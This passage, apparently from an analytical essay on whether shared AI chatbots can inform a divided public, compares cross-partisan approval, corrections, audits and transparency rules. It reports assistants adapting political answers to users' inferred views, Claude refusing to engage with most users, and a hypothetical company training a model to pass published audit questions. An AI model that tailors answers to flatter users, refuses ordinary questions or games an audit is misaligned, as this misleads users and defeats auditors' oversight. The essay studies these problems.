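Leaving this decision to voters from both sides wouldn't solve the problem, because people can approve of a false answer. Suppose an accurate answer says plainly that one party's claim is wrong, and 80% of one side but only 50% of the other approve of it. A second answer falsely says that experts are divided, and 65% of each side approve of it. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so Stray and colleagues' rule would pick the false one, because the gap in approval between the sides is smaller.

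Stray and colleagues avoided the problem of shared error by choosing disputes about values, such as carbon taxes, rather than factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having to satisfy both sides would encourage accuracy on factual questions too, but they haven't tested this. It would be safer to rule out false answers using evidence, and use both sides' approval only to choose among the rest. Someone would still have to judge the evidence, and the result won't be trusted by people who distrust that person.

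### Corrections that reach everyone

Even a carefully designed shared source will sometimes be wrong. Outsiders then need a way to find the mistake, and the correction needs to reach the people who saw the mistake.

Sharing a source can make mistakes easier to find. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so a journalist who caught one wrong verdict could reasonably assume that other users had received it too. Mistakes are harder to find when a chatbot tailors its answers, because nobody else can see what it told a particular user.

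Repairing the chatbot corrects the error only for people who ask again. If it gives 100,000 people the wrong immigration figure before anyone notices, and a fifth of them later ask again, the other 80,000 will still have the wrong figure. The company could notify them, but it would need a record of who received which answer, which amounts to a list of people's political questions.

The evidence for such notices is indirect. The correction that undid the effect of an AI's arguments for conspiracy theories came within minutes, but Community Notes usually appear after most of a post's audience has seen it.

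A system that corrects only some mistakes could also do harm. He and colleagues cite research in which people took false content to be true when it had no warning label. If Ruth gets used to receiving corrections, she may trust an uncorrected answer more than she did before. It's also unclear whether both sides would believe a correction from the company that had misled them.

### Outside audits and limits on owners

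Auditors test a chatbot's political even-handedness by asking it many questions and checking whether its answers favor one side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests that they also need to vary who seems to be asking. The study created 7,500 conversations with assistants from six companies, on subjects ranging from abortion to pineapple on pizza. The assistants' political behavior depended on the user. Claude, for example, refused to engage with most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not adopt their views.

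*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it about unrelated topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it had inferred. When it had no information about the user, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

A chatbot's answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot, then named Bard, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. An audit that used one anonymous account in one language would miss differences between accounts and languages. A thorough audit is expensive, and a single update to the chatbot can make it out of date.

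Stray and colleagues point out that AI companies' own tests don't ask people on each side to rate the answers. The researchers have published their 200 questions and 1,600 answers so that others can repeat their test. But a company could then train its model to do well on those questions and leave its other answers unchanged.

Audits can reveal that an owner has changed the answers, but they can't prevent it. Stronger rules might require companies to publish the instructions they give their models, announce changes to political answers in advance, and let outsiders test major updates before release. If a government enforced these rules, it could also use them to make the answers favour its own views, so an independent body would be safer.

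Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps people resist influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive when people were told that the chatbots were trying to persuade them. About 95% to 96% of the chatbots' claims were accurate whether or not people had been told, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result.

Disclosure might weaken useful corrections too, although debunking dialogues still worked when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Publicizing an audit that found bias could also weaken useful corrections, much like the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

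### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways of informing a divided public. In two of them, an answer appears only if people on both sides approve it, as in Community Notes. "Human sources only" means news outlets, professional fact-checkers and notes that people write. "Capture" means an owner, a government or an organized group gains control over what people see.

The scores for shared error are all inferred, because nobody has measured how often both parties are wrong together under each arrangement. A veto by human raters should catch mistakes that favor one side, but not those that both sides believe. Human sources don't get the best possible score either. The break-even condition implies that a shared AI reduces accuracy only slightly on questions where both sides would have made the same mistake without it.

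Requiring raters' approval gives some protection against capture because they can reject what an owner's AI writes. But on X, the same company runs both the main AI writer and the scoring system, and an organized minority can block accurate notes. Adding other companies' AIs would reduce the owner's control over what gets written, but not over the scoring.

| Arrangement | Reach | Agreement between the sides | Exposure to shared error | Resistance to capture |
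|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, unchecked | High (evidence) | Medium (evidence) | High (inference) | Low (evidence) |
| One AI with cross-partisan approval | Medium (evidence) | High for what appears (evidence) | Medium (inference) | Medium (inference) |
| Several AIs with cross-partisan approval | Medium (inference) | High for what appears, lower if each side also uses its own AI (inference) | Medium, but lower than with one AI (inference) | Medium to high (inference) |
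| Human sources only | Low (evidence) | Low (evidence) | Low to medium (inference) | Medium to high (inference) |
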